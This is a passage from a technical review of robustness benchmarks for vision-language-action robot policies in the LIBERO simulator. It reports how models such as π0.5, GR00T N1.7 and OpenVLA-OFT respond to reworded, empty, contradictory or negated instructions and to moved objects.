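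The displacement curve and the results for moved objects and changed appearance are still valid, because these tests are supposed to keep the original instruction. In the corrected evaluation, π0.5 succeeded in 34.2% of attempts on Goal after a position swap, close to the original 38%.

The rollouts with nonsense instructions are a separate demonstration, and no source reports that the fault affected them. The weaker point they support would hold without them, because another policy scored 100% on Object with unreadable instructions.

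According to *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), LIBERO-Plus appends the settings of the test, such as the camera or lighting parameters, to the instructions in 8,493 of its 10,030 test tasks. The other 1,537 tasks, which have deliberately reworded instructions, don't contain this extra text. *MiniWAM* (2026) describes removing the same kind of text before testing. A camera test with the extra text changes both the view and the instruction, so a failure could come from either. It is therefore risky to compare the harm done by wording with the harm done by cameras or lighting.

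### The corrected LIBERO-PRO scores

Chen, Hou and colleagues applied the fix and published new scores in September 2026, using the official checkpoints of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Each score comes from 500 rollouts. They left out the background tests because the public release lacks the necessary files.

| Policy and suite | Familiar tasks | Reworded | New appearance | Position swap | Changed task |
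|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Spatial | 98.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 46.6% | 53.0% |
| π0.5, Object | 98.6% | 99.0% | 94.4% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
| π0.5, Goal | 96.4% | 94.6% | 88.8% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
| π0.5, Long | 91.8% | 90.8% | 66.8% | 9.4% | 17.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, Spatial | 93.6% | 88.8% | 93.0% | 1.2% | 51.4% |
| GR00T N1.7, Object | 95.6% | 97.6% | 86.0% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, Goal | 94.2% | 93.8% | 76.0% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
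| GR00T N1.7, Long | 89.0% | 88.4% | 54.6% | 0.2% | 10.2% |

The reworded instructions now reach the policy, and success rates still fall only slightly. The largest drop is 4.8 points, for GR00T on Spatial. On Goal, the scene does not identify the task, so the policy must still have used the new wording to select the right task in more than 93% of attempts.

New appearances can lower success rates, especially on Long, where GR00T loses 34 points. Still, within each suite, each policy does better on both nuisance tests than on either counterfactual test.

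On position swaps, π0.5 succeeds between 9 and 47% of the time, and GR00T almost never does. On the changed tasks, success is at least 42 percentage points lower than on familiar tasks, though it does not collapse completely as it did in the original paper. Both policies do far better on the changed tasks in the Spatial suite than on those in any other suite.

A low score could also mean that the changed tasks are impossible or that the new instruction still doesn't reach the policy. To check, Chen, Hou and colleagues wrote a script that reads the target's name from the instruction delivered to the policy, looks up the object's true position in the simulator and moves the object to the basket. The script completed 90 of 100 attempts at the changed Object tasks, where π0.5 succeeds 11% of the time, so the instructions do reach the policy and the tasks can be done. But the script doesn't have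 to find anything in an image, so its success rate doesn't show how hard the tasks are for a policy that must.

### When a change of wording does matter

The rewordings in LIBERO-PRO barely affected π0.5, but harder ones cause more trouble. LIBERO-Para contains 4,092 paraphrased instructions. According to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), 870 reword the action, 259 the object and 2,963 both. The policies in that paper were trained only on Goal demonstrations and then tested on the full set, which suggests that the paraphrases are of instructions from Goal, where the policy needs the instruction.

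*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested models on LIBERO-Para without further training and found success rates from 51.2% to 82.2%. OpenPI, the open release of the π models, came first on LIBERO-Plus with 85.3% but fourth on LIBERO-Para, where UnifoLM-VLA-0 led. Which models seem robust to language can therefore depend on how the testers wrote the paraphrases.

People also add details to commands that are irrelevant to the task. In *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*, Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues (2026) inserted irrelevant text before or after the instruction. Some of it was unrelated to the scene, such as a remark about gloomy weather, and some mentioned objects, such as "the bowl is in the basket". They also asked crowdworkers to rephrase each instruction and had experts discard versions that changed the meaning. Each score below comes from 150 trials.

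| Policy and suite | Original | Human paraphrase | Unrelated remark, 3–5 words | Remark about an object's location, 3–5 words | Unrelated remark, 7–10 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Goal | 77.5% | 58.2% | 43.5% | 25.5% | 18.9% |
| OpenVLA, Object | 87.3% | 80.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% | 56.2% |
| π0, Goal | 91.5% | 78.5% | 77.9% | 55.6% | 44.8% |
| π0, Object | 97.5% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

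Both policies lose more on Goal than on Object, which is expected if the scene can make up for a confusing instruction on Object but not on Goal. A short remark about where something is lowers success more than an unrelated remark of the same length, particularly on Goal. The lookup that Chen, Hou and colleagues propose would explain this, because the name of another object could make a different task the nearest match. Another possible explanation is that the policy does look for the named object but mistakes which one the speaker wants.

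The Object rows are evidence that policies do not ignore language altogether. A longer irrelevant remark lowers OpenVLA's success rate there by 31 points, so strange text can evidently disrupt a policy's movements even when the policy does not need the text to choose a task.

OpenVLA-OFT is a sharper example because Fei and colleagues found that a blank instruction did not affect its success on Object. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant clauses to the instructions of seven models while leaving the original request intact. With one added clause, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.5% of its normal success rate and AVA-VLA kept 1.6%, while the other five kept between about 60 and 73%. OpenVLA-OFT kept around 65% under the benchmark's other language changes (paraphrases, typing errors and missing details).

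A policy that never used its instruction could not fail this way, but the failure may have little to do with the instruction's meaning. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest checking how the software formats the instruction, the model's attention and the range of its training data. A model trained only on short commands may produce poor movements when the text is longer.

### More recent benchmarks

Newer benchmarks cover more policies and more kinds of change, including changes during a rollout. The table gives the highest score in each study, but the tasks and scoring differ too much to compare rows.

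| Benchmark | Change | Best policy tested | Success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | Seven kinds, mostly visual | OpenPI | 85.3% | *IndustrialVLA-Bench* |
| LIBERO-Para | Paraphrased instructions | UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 82.2% | *IndustrialVLA-Bench* |
| LIBERO-MOR | 22 kinds, from blur to delayed actions | π0.5 | 62.7% | Chen, Li and colleagues |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0, set before the rollout | 22 kinds | MolmoAct2 | 71.2% | *LIBERO-Pro2.0* |
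| LIBERO-Pro2.0, introduced during the rollout | 20 kinds | LingBot-VA | 81.8% | *LIBERO-Pro2.0* |
| LIBERO-MAX | One event partway through | MolmoAct2 | 66.9% | Zhang, Jin and colleagues |
| LIBERO-X, hardest level | Positions, objects and wording together | π0.5 | 18.0% | Wang and colleagues |

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 policies on eight tasks. Wording changes were among the easiest categories, with most policies succeeding more than 85% of the time. The category that includes moved objects and moved destinations was much harder. No policy exceeded 64% when these changes were in place from the start, though LingBot-VA, which learns to predict future images as well as actions, reached 77% when they came partway through. Late changes may be easier because the policy begins from a familiar scene. But when the destination moved during a rollout, LingBot-VA succeeded only 29% of the time, compared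 with 57% when it had moved beforehand.

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of a mid-task change by running each of 8,000 cases twice. Both runs use identical actions up to a chosen moment, when the arm is approaching an object. One run then continues normally, while the other is interrupted by an event such as the target moving, the lights changing or an obstacle appearing. Any difference in the success rate therefore comes from the event and not from an unlucky start.

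Success rates for all fourteen policies fell by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points after the event. Moving the target or the destination lowered them by 21 to 52 points, while changing appearance or adding clutter lowered them by 1 to 16. Shifting the camera or adding image noise also caused large drops. These changes require a policy to read the image better but not to go to a different destination, so large losses are not unique to counterfactual changes.

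LIBERO-MAX takes 2,400 of its cases from LIBERO-PRO. Any incorrect instruction in those cases would lower the scores of both runs, so the difference between the runs is a safer measure than either score alone. However, the difference can't show a drop for a policy that already fails in the normal run. SmolVLA, for example, succeeded in only 0.4% of the cases taken from LIBERO-PRO's position tests, before any event occurred.

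In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested changes in combination rather than separately. They collected 2,520 new demonstrations across 100 scenes, averaging six tasks per scene so that a model could not identify the task from the scene alone. They trained five models on these data and tested them at five levels, each adding a new difficulty to the previous ones.

| Level | Added difficulty | π0.5 | Average of five models |
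|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts in position | 65.2% | 39.4% |
| 2 | Larger shifts | 53.2% | 29.6% |
| 3 | Objects trade places, extra objects appear | 36.0% | 17.0% |
| 4 | New colours, textures and unfamiliar objects | 24.1% | 11.5% |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 18.0% | 8.2% |

Rearranging the objects at level 3 causes the largest drop, 12.7 points on average, and removes the largest share of the remaining successes, about 43%. More varied training scenes did not prevent this drop. Rewording at level 5 causes the smallest drop, 3.3 points, but few successes remain by then, and it removes more than a quarter of them. The policies had to finish within 1.1 times the average human time, which helps explain the low scores at level 1.

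### What an average hides

Many benchmarks summarise a policy with a single average over all their changes. If a fraction *w* of the tests are nuisance changes, the average is

average = *w* · (success on nuisance changes) + (1 − *w*) · (success on counterfactual changes)

Suppose three out of four tests are nuisance changes and the fourth is counterfactual. A policy that always performs the familiar task could score 100% on the first three and 0% on the fourth, averaging 75%, but it will fetch the wrong object whenever the request or the layout changes. A policy that always finds the right object but drops it in a quarter of attempts also averages 75%, and it only needs a better grip.

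The corrected LIBERO-PRO scores show the same effect. On position swaps alone, π0.5 averages 27% and GR00T 1%. Averaged over all four changes and all four suites, π0.5 scores 59% and GR00T 48%, which makes them look moderately robust and fairly similar.

The weighting of tasks in LIBERO-Plus makes it even easier for a policy to score well with a shortcut. Only 1,525 of its 10,030 tasks change the object layout, and some of those add objects without moving the target. A policy could fail all 1,525 and still score 85%. Fei and colleagues also removed tasks that all or most of their models solved, so the total score depends partly on which models they used to select the tasks.

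Training on the same kinds of change that a benchmark tests can raise such an average without solving the underlying problem. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 generated demonstrations with new cameras, lighting, wording and distracting objects, but no moved targets. Its LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Wang and colleagues later tested OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-X after fine-tuning it on LIBERO-Plus, and it scored 0.9% at the easiest level. The same model trained on LIBERO-X's own demonstrations scored 29.0%. The second model had the advantage of training on matching scenes and tasks, but the comparison shows that a gain on one set of changes may carry over poorly to another.

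A small drop in points can also be misleading when a policy rarely succeeds in normal runs. In LIBERO-MAX, SmolVLA lost the fewest points of the fourteen policies after an event, 11.0, but it had succeeded in only 26.1% of the normal runs, and it failed after the event in more than half of the cases it had solved. MolmoAct2 lost 13.4 points but failed in only about a fifth of the cases it had solved.

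### What a success rate cannot say about the cause

Separating nuisance from counterfactual changes shows where a policy fails, but not always why. A policy that scores zero on a position swap may be ignoring the instruction or replaying a motion, or it may have identified the right object but been unable to reach its new position. Chen, Hou and colleagues' script shows that the changed Object tasks are possible, but not that π0.5 has learned the movements they need.

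A score such as GR00T's 10.0% on Goal's changed tasks could mean either that the policy always completes one of the ten tasks and never the others, or that it completes each of them occasionally.

On Goal, π0.5 succeeds with reworded instructions, so it does not ignore language there. But it succeeds on only 21.2% of the changed tasks. These results could come from an instruction shortcut, or from a policy that understands the new request but cannot carry it out. To tell the two apart, researchers have to record where the arm goes when it fails, or give the policy instructions that contradict the scene's usual task.

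## Tests that change only the instruction

To find out what a robot arm does when it fails, several studies from 2026 repeatedly started a robot from the same position and changed only the instruction. They show that the same policy can follow instructions almost perfectly in one LIBERO suite and hardly at all in another.

### Same start, different words

The experimenter loads a saved starting state, with every object in a fixed place, and runs the policy from it once for each instruction. Flow-matching policies also start from random noise, so careful studies reuse the random seed as well. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran GR00T policies with an empty instruction and different seeds. A given starting state led to the same outcome under two seeds only 47 to 65% of the time.

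The simulator can also check the success predicate of every task possible in the scene, not just the requested one. This distinguishes an arm that does nothing useful from one that completes the wrong task. With an empty instruction, one of the GR00T policies completed one of the scene's ten tasks in 63.0% of rollouts, but completed the task that belonged to its starting state in only 6.5%.

### Asking for a different object

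*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that keeps LIBERO's layouts and adds 50 new tasks that the robot could carry out in them. Some ask for an object that was only background during training, and others for a different grocery item, a longer job or an object absent from the fine-tuning data. For both the requested task and the task the policy had learned in that scene, the researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the target object and whether the robot completed the task. The table gives averages over the four suites.

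| Policy | Touches requested object | Touches training-task object | Completes request | Completes training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT completes the old task in more than three quarters of rollouts although nobody asked for it, so most of its failures are not clumsiness. The other two policies are more mixed. When the request is for a former background object, π0 touches the right object in 70.9% of rollouts but completes the task in only 34.4%. Some of its failures there must come after the arm has reached the right thing. (The two touch rates in that suite add up to 108%, so the arm sometimes touches both objects, and a touch is not proof of a choice.)

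Fang and colleagues also mapped where π0.5 grasped in 50 trials under each kind of instruction. With the usual instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the training-task object, and with no instruction they still centred on it. With a new instruction, they spread over both that object and the newly requested one. The new instruction therefore shifts the grasps toward the requested object, but often not far enough.

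Removing the training-task object from the table raised the average rate of touching the requested object from 39.0% to 64.4%, and average success from 20.0% to 40.0%. Fang and colleagues conclude that the familiar object attracts the arm. This is probably right, although removing an object would also help a policy that chose between objects at random. With that object gone, OpenVLA-OFT still touched the requested object in only 31.9% of rollouts.

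In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a narrower test on the Object suite, which has ten scenes with six grocery items each. They replaced the target's name with each of the other five names in turn and left the rest of the sentence alone, so "pick up the ketchup" became "pick up the milk". They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict video as well as actions.

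The four policies went for the original item in 86.5 to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5 to 13.0%. In six scenes with a physical arm, π0.5 went for the original item in 80.8% of trials and GR00T did so in 94.2%.

These percentages also help distinguish the two shortcuts. With an instruction shortcut, the arm would go to where the milk stood in the milk demonstrations. The audit by Allada and colleagues found that the ten Object targets occupy only two places on the table, with five targets at each. At most four of the five alternatives in each scene can therefore share the ketchup's place, so an arm that went to the named item's usual place would end up at the original target in at most 80% of trials. All four policies exceed that. This limit holds only if the demonstrations use the same two places as the test states, and π0.5 exceeds it only slightly, but a scene shortcut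 explains the other three results much better.

### Which part of the request fails

Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, asked whether some parts of an instruction have more effect than others. They added 59 tasks to the original 40, each in an unchanged LIBERO layout, and checked in the simulator that each new task was physically possible. They ran π0.5 for 20 rollouts per task. It succeeded in 93.8% of rollouts on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

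| What the new instruction changes | Example | New tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object to pick up | Ramekin instead of bowl | 38 | 29.3% |
| Destination | Stove instead of plate | 13 | 0.0% |
| Description that picks out one of two similar objects | Bowl beside the plate instead of bowl beside the ramekin | 5 | 11.0% |
| Action | Open the drawer instead of moving the bowl | 3 | 31.7% |

The success rate of zero covers 260 rollouts, so it is not due to chance. Hou and Zhao go too far in inferring that the destination is the part of the instruction that π0.5 neglects most, because π0.5 can clearly respond to a destination when the demonstrations for that scene include several. Three of the original Goal tasks ask for the same bowl on the stove, on the plate or on top of the cabinet, and π0.5's success rate on Goal as a whole is above 90%. By contrast, each of the 13 new tasks pairs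 an object with a destination that the demonstrations for the scene never paired.

Success on the tasks with a new object ranged from 0 to 80%. Hou and Zhao suggest that π0.5 succeeds when a new request happens to resemble something from training. But success rates don't show what the arm did in the failed rollouts.

### Why the same policies obey on Goal

The results on Object seem to conflict with a result on Goal. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar started OpenVLA-OFT from the opening state of one Goal task and gave it the instruction for another. The model completed the instructed task in 97% of rollouts.

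Xie and Alanwar's own results rule out the explanation that OpenVLA-OFT follows instructions better than the policies Jiang and colleagues tested. With the same kind of swap on Object, OpenVLA-OFT completed the newly named task in 0 to 1% of rollouts and the scene's own task in 97 to 100%. They had used a separately trained checkpoint for each suite, so they repeated the test with a single checkpoint trained on all four. That checkpoint completed the newly named task 98% of the time on Goal and 0% on Object.

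The same split appears for GR00T N1.7 when two studies are put side by side.

| Policy | Goal: completes newly named task | Object: completes newly named task | Object: completes original task | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one checkpoint per suite | 97% | 0–1% | 97–100% | Xie and Alanwar |
| π0.5 | 97% | 28% | 30% | Xie and Alanwar |
| π0.5 | – | 11.5% | 69.5% | Jiang and colleagues |
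| GR00T N1.7 | 92.0% and 96.0% (two checkpoints) | 0.5% | 90.9% | Jang and colleagues (Goal), Jiang and colleagues (Object) |
| Fast-WAM | – | 0.0% | 95.0% | Jiang and colleagues |
| LingBot-VA | – | 1.3% | 84.4% | Jiang and colleagues |

The suite explains the clash, then, and what sets Goal apart is that its ten tasks share a scene. Jiang and colleagues' own data point the same way. When they replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, such as one about a rusty lamp, their four policies completed the original task in 49.2 to 87.0% of rollouts on Object but only 4.0 to 12.0% on Goal. (They also tried replacing only the nouns. That test is hard to interpret, because the list of words to replace lacks "stove", "milk" and "ketchup", so many instructions kept the word that identifies the task.)

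Fang and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed the language input. OpenVLA-OFT kept 98.2% success on Object and 85.0% on Long but fell to 10.0% on Goal. Xie and Alanwar report the same pattern in LIBERO-Plus's blank-instruction test, where OpenVLA-OFT kept most of its success on Object and lost most of it on Goal.

The shared scene doesn't reveal the task, so a policy trained on Goal has to use the words. But that policy has also seen all ten instructions with the same table, whereas a policy trained on Object has seen the milk instruction only with the milk scene's arrangement. Jang and colleagues found no significant difference between the starting positions of the ten Goal tasks. Swapping instructions on Goal is therefore almost the same as running the ordinary test for the other task, which is why their two GR00T checkpoints scored 92.0% and 96.0% after the swap, compared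 with 92.5% and 96.0% before it.

Testing a policy on an unfamiliar request in a shared scene would distinguish these two explanations. The closest evidence is the corrected LIBERO-PRO scores from Chen, Hou and colleagues, where both π0.5 and GR00T failed at Goal's changed tasks most of the time. Training in a scene where only the words identify the task evidently teaches a policy to tell the trained instructions apart, but not to carry out a new one. So 97% on Goal is strong evidence that these policies don't ignore language, but weak evidence that they can find what the words refer to.

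Studies disagree about how π0.5 responds to a changed instruction. When Xie and Alanwar named a different item in the Object suite, π0.5 completed the new task in 28% of rollouts, the original in 30% and neither in 42%. They conclude that some training methods produce policies that ignore an unneeded instruction, while others leave it some influence, which interferes when the instruction and the scene conflict. But in Jiang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 completed the original task in 69.5% of trials, and in LIBERO-CF's similar suite it did so in 66.8%. Xie and Alanwar used a version fine-tuned and released through Hugging Face's LeRobot software, while Jiang and colleagues worked from Physical Intelligence's own code. A difference between the releases is a likely cause, but nobody has tested them side by side, so it would be unwise to attribute any of these percentages to π0.5's architecture.

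### An attempt to create a scene shortcut

If policies use the scene whenever it identifies the task, adding a visual clue to each Goal task should make them stop using the instruction. To test this, Xie and Alanwar painted a small square in the corner of every training image, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks. They fine-tuned one copy of the base OpenVLA model on these images and another on the same images without the square.

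The square had almost no effect. When it indicated one task and the instruction named another, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of rollouts, compared with 93% for the copy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, the square should have been enough to identify the task, but the policy completed that task only 7 to 8% of the time.

Xie and Alanwar attribute this to OpenVLA's earlier robot training, which had already taught it to connect instructions with actions, so it could fit the Goal demonstrations using the words before it learned anything about the square. On Object, they suggest that the model relies on the layout because its image encoder already represents the layout well. Both explanations fit the earlier point that the data alone do not determine which shortcut a network learns.

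This was only one experiment, with about 15,000 steps of a light form of fine-tuning. A coloured square in a corner may also be harder to learn from than an arrangement of groceries, which the policy has to process anyway to control the arm. Still, the result suggests that a policy will not always learn a shortcut that is present in its training data.

### What the arm does with no instruction

On Goal, the picture does not identify the task, so a policy with no instruction has no basis for choosing one. The safe response would be to stay still. Jang and colleagues measured how often policies do so.

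They took 200 starting states, 20 from each Goal task, and ran six checkpoints from each state for up to 300 steps. A rollout counted as staying still if the hand moved less than 5 cm, the gripper touched nothing and no task was completed. The checkpoints included Evo-1, a small VLA, and a GR00T checkpoint that the researchers had fine-tuned on 200 Goal demonstrations. The second column below gives success on the requested task. The next three give the share of rollouts in which the robot completed any of the ten tasks.

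| Checkpoint | Usual instruction | Empty | "do something" | "xxx" | Commonest task when empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% | Bowl on plate |
| GR00T N1.7, researchers' fine-tune | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% | Wine bottle on rack |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% | Bowl on plate |
| GR00T N1.7, official | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% | Bowl on cabinet |
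| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% | Bowl on plate |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | Turn on stove |

Every checkpoint moved in every rollout under all of these instructions. With an empty instruction, five of the six completed some task in 30.5 to 94.0% of rollouts. π0.5 completed a task almost as often without an instruction as with one, and it put the bowl on the plate in 119 of 200 rollouts.

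SmolVLA rarely completed a task, but it still moved. With an empty instruction, its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of 200 rollouts. With "do something", the gripper usually touched nothing, though in those rollouts it typically travelled about 42 cm. SmolVLA is the weakest policy on ordinary instructions, so its low completion rate may reflect poor execution more than the lack of a default task.

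The training data explain the constant motion fairly well. Every demonstration shows a person doing a task, and some teams delete the steps in which the arm does not move. A policy trained this way has no examples in which the right response is to do nothing.

The choice of default task is harder to explain. All six checkpoints started from the same 200 states but did not all favour the same task, so something in each checkpoint's training, and not the scene alone, must determine the default. Xie and Alanwar saw similar behaviour in OpenVLA-OFT, which turned on the stove or put the bowl on it when its instruction was gibberish or missing. Such default tasks explain the scores of about 10% on Goal without a readable instruction.

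Experimenters also have to check what text the network receives when the instruction is empty. LeRobot's software for GR00T replaces an empty instruction with "Perform the task." by default, so two teams that both report an empty instruction may have tested different inputs.

### Requests that cannot be carried out

Jang and colleagues also gave their two GR00T checkpoints requests that no robot could carry out in the scene, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither checkpoint stayed still in any of the 400 rollouts, and they completed one of the scene's ordinary tasks in 61.0% and 73.0% of rollouts. When the request involved an object missing from the scene, such as a refrigerator to be opened, the researchers' own checkpoint completed a task in 63.5% of rollouts.

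The words still affected which task the arm performed. Jang and colleagues gave the missing-object sentences to four separately fine-tuned versions of GR00T, and each sentence produced the same pattern of outcomes in all four. This fits a policy that matches an impossible request to a demonstrated one, as in the lookup that Chen, Hou and colleagues propose. However, the two checkpoints tested on impossible actions differed in which task they performed, so simply matching words cannot fully explain the behaviour.

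Other researchers have used impossible requests to argue that policies don't use their instructions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, introduced the term "linguistic blindness" for policies that carry on with a plausible action when the instruction contradicts the scene. Their benchmark, ICBench, rewrites the instructions of 30 tasks from Spatial, Object and Goal in four ways. It gives the object a false colour, gives the destination a false colour, does both, or asks for an impossible position, such as putting the wine bottle under the cabinet. Each version gets 50 rollouts. The score is a difference between two success rates, both measured on the original task:

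grounding score = success with the normal instruction − success with the contradictory instruction

If a policy succeeds 95% of the time with "black bowl" in the instruction and 93% with "white bowl", its score is the 2-point difference, which counts as blindness to the instruction. π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT often kept high success rates under contradictory instructions, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that visual cues frequently dominate the models' actions.

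The score alone cannot support that conclusion. If the only bowl on the table is black, a person asked for the white bowl might well hand over the black one. The score would also rise if odd wording disturbed the arm's movements, as irrelevant remarks do. On Goal, a high success rate under a contradictory instruction is evidence against blindness, because a policy that ignored the instruction would do its default task and succeed only about 10% of the time. To put the bottle on top of the cabinet when told to put it under the cabinet, the policy has to use the words "wine bottle" and "cabinet". It fails to respond to "under", which is a narrower fault than ignoring language.

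### Prohibitions

The same fault is clearer when the instruction is a prohibition. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, told OpenVLA not to do one of the Goal tasks, with sentences such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". They checked the success predicates for all ten tasks at every step. OpenVLA did the forbidden task in 95 of 120 rollouts (79%). It stalled in the other 25, and it never completed any of the nine allowed tasks.

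The prohibitions probably did not cause the stalls. OpenVLA completes 78% of Goal tasks when given the normal instruction, and all of its failures there were stalls too. Srivastava and Aqlan could compare a prohibition with the plain request from the same starting state in 92 cases. OpenVLA did the task 76 times when told not to and 81 times when told to, a difference that chance could easily produce.

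| Wording | Did the forbidden task |
|---|---|
| "not" | 27 of 30 |
| "do not" | 27 of 30 |
| "don't" | 12 of 20 |
| "never" | 13 of 20 |
| "you must not" | 16 of 20 |

OpenVLA did the forbidden task four times in five because it ignored the negation and used the rest of the instruction to choose a task. A policy that ignored the whole instruction would do the forbidden task only when that task happened to be its default. None of the ten instructions in OpenVLA's fine-tuning data contains a negation, so fine-tuning did not teach it to follow one. The experiment covers one older model in one scene and forbids only entire tasks. It does not test whether policies respect a limit on *how* they do a task, such as keeping away from a hot pan.

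Srivastava and Aqlan also tried 24 requests that combined familiar parts in new ways. In five of the rollouts, OpenVLA did a similar training task instead. For example, when asked to put the cream cheese on the stove, it put the bowl there.

### Changing the request partway through

All the tests so far change the instruction before the arm moves. Srivastava and Aqlan also changed it partway through 285 rollouts, switching from one task to another that involved the same object. OpenVLA completed the new task in 99 of them (35%), stalled in 163 and completed some other task in 23. Success depended heavily on the pair of tasks, ranging from 0 of 24 rollouts for one switch to 24 of 24 for another. It was also less common when the instruction changed later in the rollout.

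Some of these failures are understandable, since the demonstrations never show a person abandoning one task for another. But the instruction may also lose much of its influence once the arm starts moving. Jang and colleagues gave their GR00T checkpoint the ten Goal instructions for a single camera view and compared the action chunks it produced. At the first step, only 11.1% of the pairs of instructions gave chunks that differed by no more than random noise could explain. By step 75, when the gripper had usually touched something, 94.6% did. Similar chunks are not always a mistake, because an arm that is already carrying a bowl may move in much the same way for a while whichever of two destinations it is heading for. But when the chunks are this similar, a correction will often have no immediate effect on the arm.

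## Tests that move the objects

When a policy fails after objects move, researchers often describe it as replaying a memorised motion. The phrase covers three behaviours. In fixed-coordinate replay, the arm repeats a recorded path regardless of what the cameras show. In a return to a remembered place, the arm's route may vary, but it always ends where the object stood in the demonstrations. In retrieval with tracking, the policy picks a familiar task and then uses the cameras to follow a target, which may be the wrong one.

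Swapping the objects' positions can't distinguish these behaviours, because each can take the arm to the object's old place, where another object now is. Moving the target a short distance is more informative, because only a policy that tracks its target will follow it.

### Where the gripper first closes

Zhang and colleagues recorded which object was nearest the gripper when a policy first commanded it to close. They compared six released policies on five tasks from the Object suite. The six included TurboVLA, a small model built for speed, and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that predicts action tokens.

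Each Object target has a training place, one of only two spots on the table. The first test swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction the same. The second kept the scene the same and changed the instruction to name a different object, one that was not at its own training place. In the second test, the arm could therefore go to three separate spots: the scene's usual target, the requested object's training place, or the requested object itself. The results table counts episodes. Any gripper closes that fit none of its columns happened elsewhere.

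| Policy | Episodes per test | Swap: old place | Swap: moved object | New request: scene's usual target | New request: requested object's training place | New request: requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
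| π0.5 | 200 | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

After a swap, five of the policies closed the gripper at the object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the moved object. They look alike in this test but respond differently to the new request. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly went where the scene's usual task would take them, which is a scene shortcut. The three π models went to where the requested object had stood in its own demonstrations, which is an instruction shortcut. Across all six policies, the gripper closed on the requested object in only 2 of 1,000 episodes.

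π0.5 is the only policy that ever reached a swapped object, and its 42 reaches need a correction. In two of the five tasks, the swap happened to put the object on the suite's other training place, where the arm might have gone from memory. Those tasks account for 14 of the reaches. The other 28 came from 120 episodes, a rate of 23%.

That rate also varies sharply by object. In a longer run on all ten Object tasks, with 50 episodes each, π0.5 reached the swapped cream cheese every time, the butter in half the episodes, the alphabet soup in 42% and the orange juice in 28%. It never reached the other six. The cream cheese and the butter had moved to the other training position, so only the soup and juice results are clear evidence that the policy found a moved object.

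Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 usually went for the scene's original item when they asked for another one, which seems to contradict the new-request result. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of requests. Zhang and colleagues requested only objects whose training place differs from the original item's. Jiang and colleagues also requested objects that share its place, and for those an instruction shortcut also leads to the original item.

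Differences in training data could explain part of the split between the two groups of policies. The OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA checkpoints in this comparison were trained only on the Object suite, while the π checkpoints were trained on all four suites, including Goal. But Xie and Alanwar's four-suite OpenVLA-OFT checkpoint also failed when asked for a different item from the Object suite, so the choice of training suites does not explain the whole split.

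### How far a policy will follow an object

The gripper's first close shows where the arm ended up but not how fixed its motion was. Zhang and colleagues therefore also placed Goal's bowl, cream cheese and wine bottle at six new positions each, at different distances from the old ones, which they left empty. The table gives the share of episodes in which the gripper first closed on the target.

| Policy | Moved less than 20 cm | 20–30 cm | More than 30 cm |
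|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |
| π0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 2.5% | 5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |

π0 and π0-FAST never reached a swapped object in the five Object tasks, but here they often followed a target that had moved less than 20 cm. The swaps on Object move the target between 18 and 38 cm, which is mostly beyond the range where these policies adjust well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that what the cameras show near the hand helps the arm refine a movement but doesn't redirect it once it is heading for a familiar place. LIBERO-PRO's displacement curve, where success also faded with distance, fits this account.

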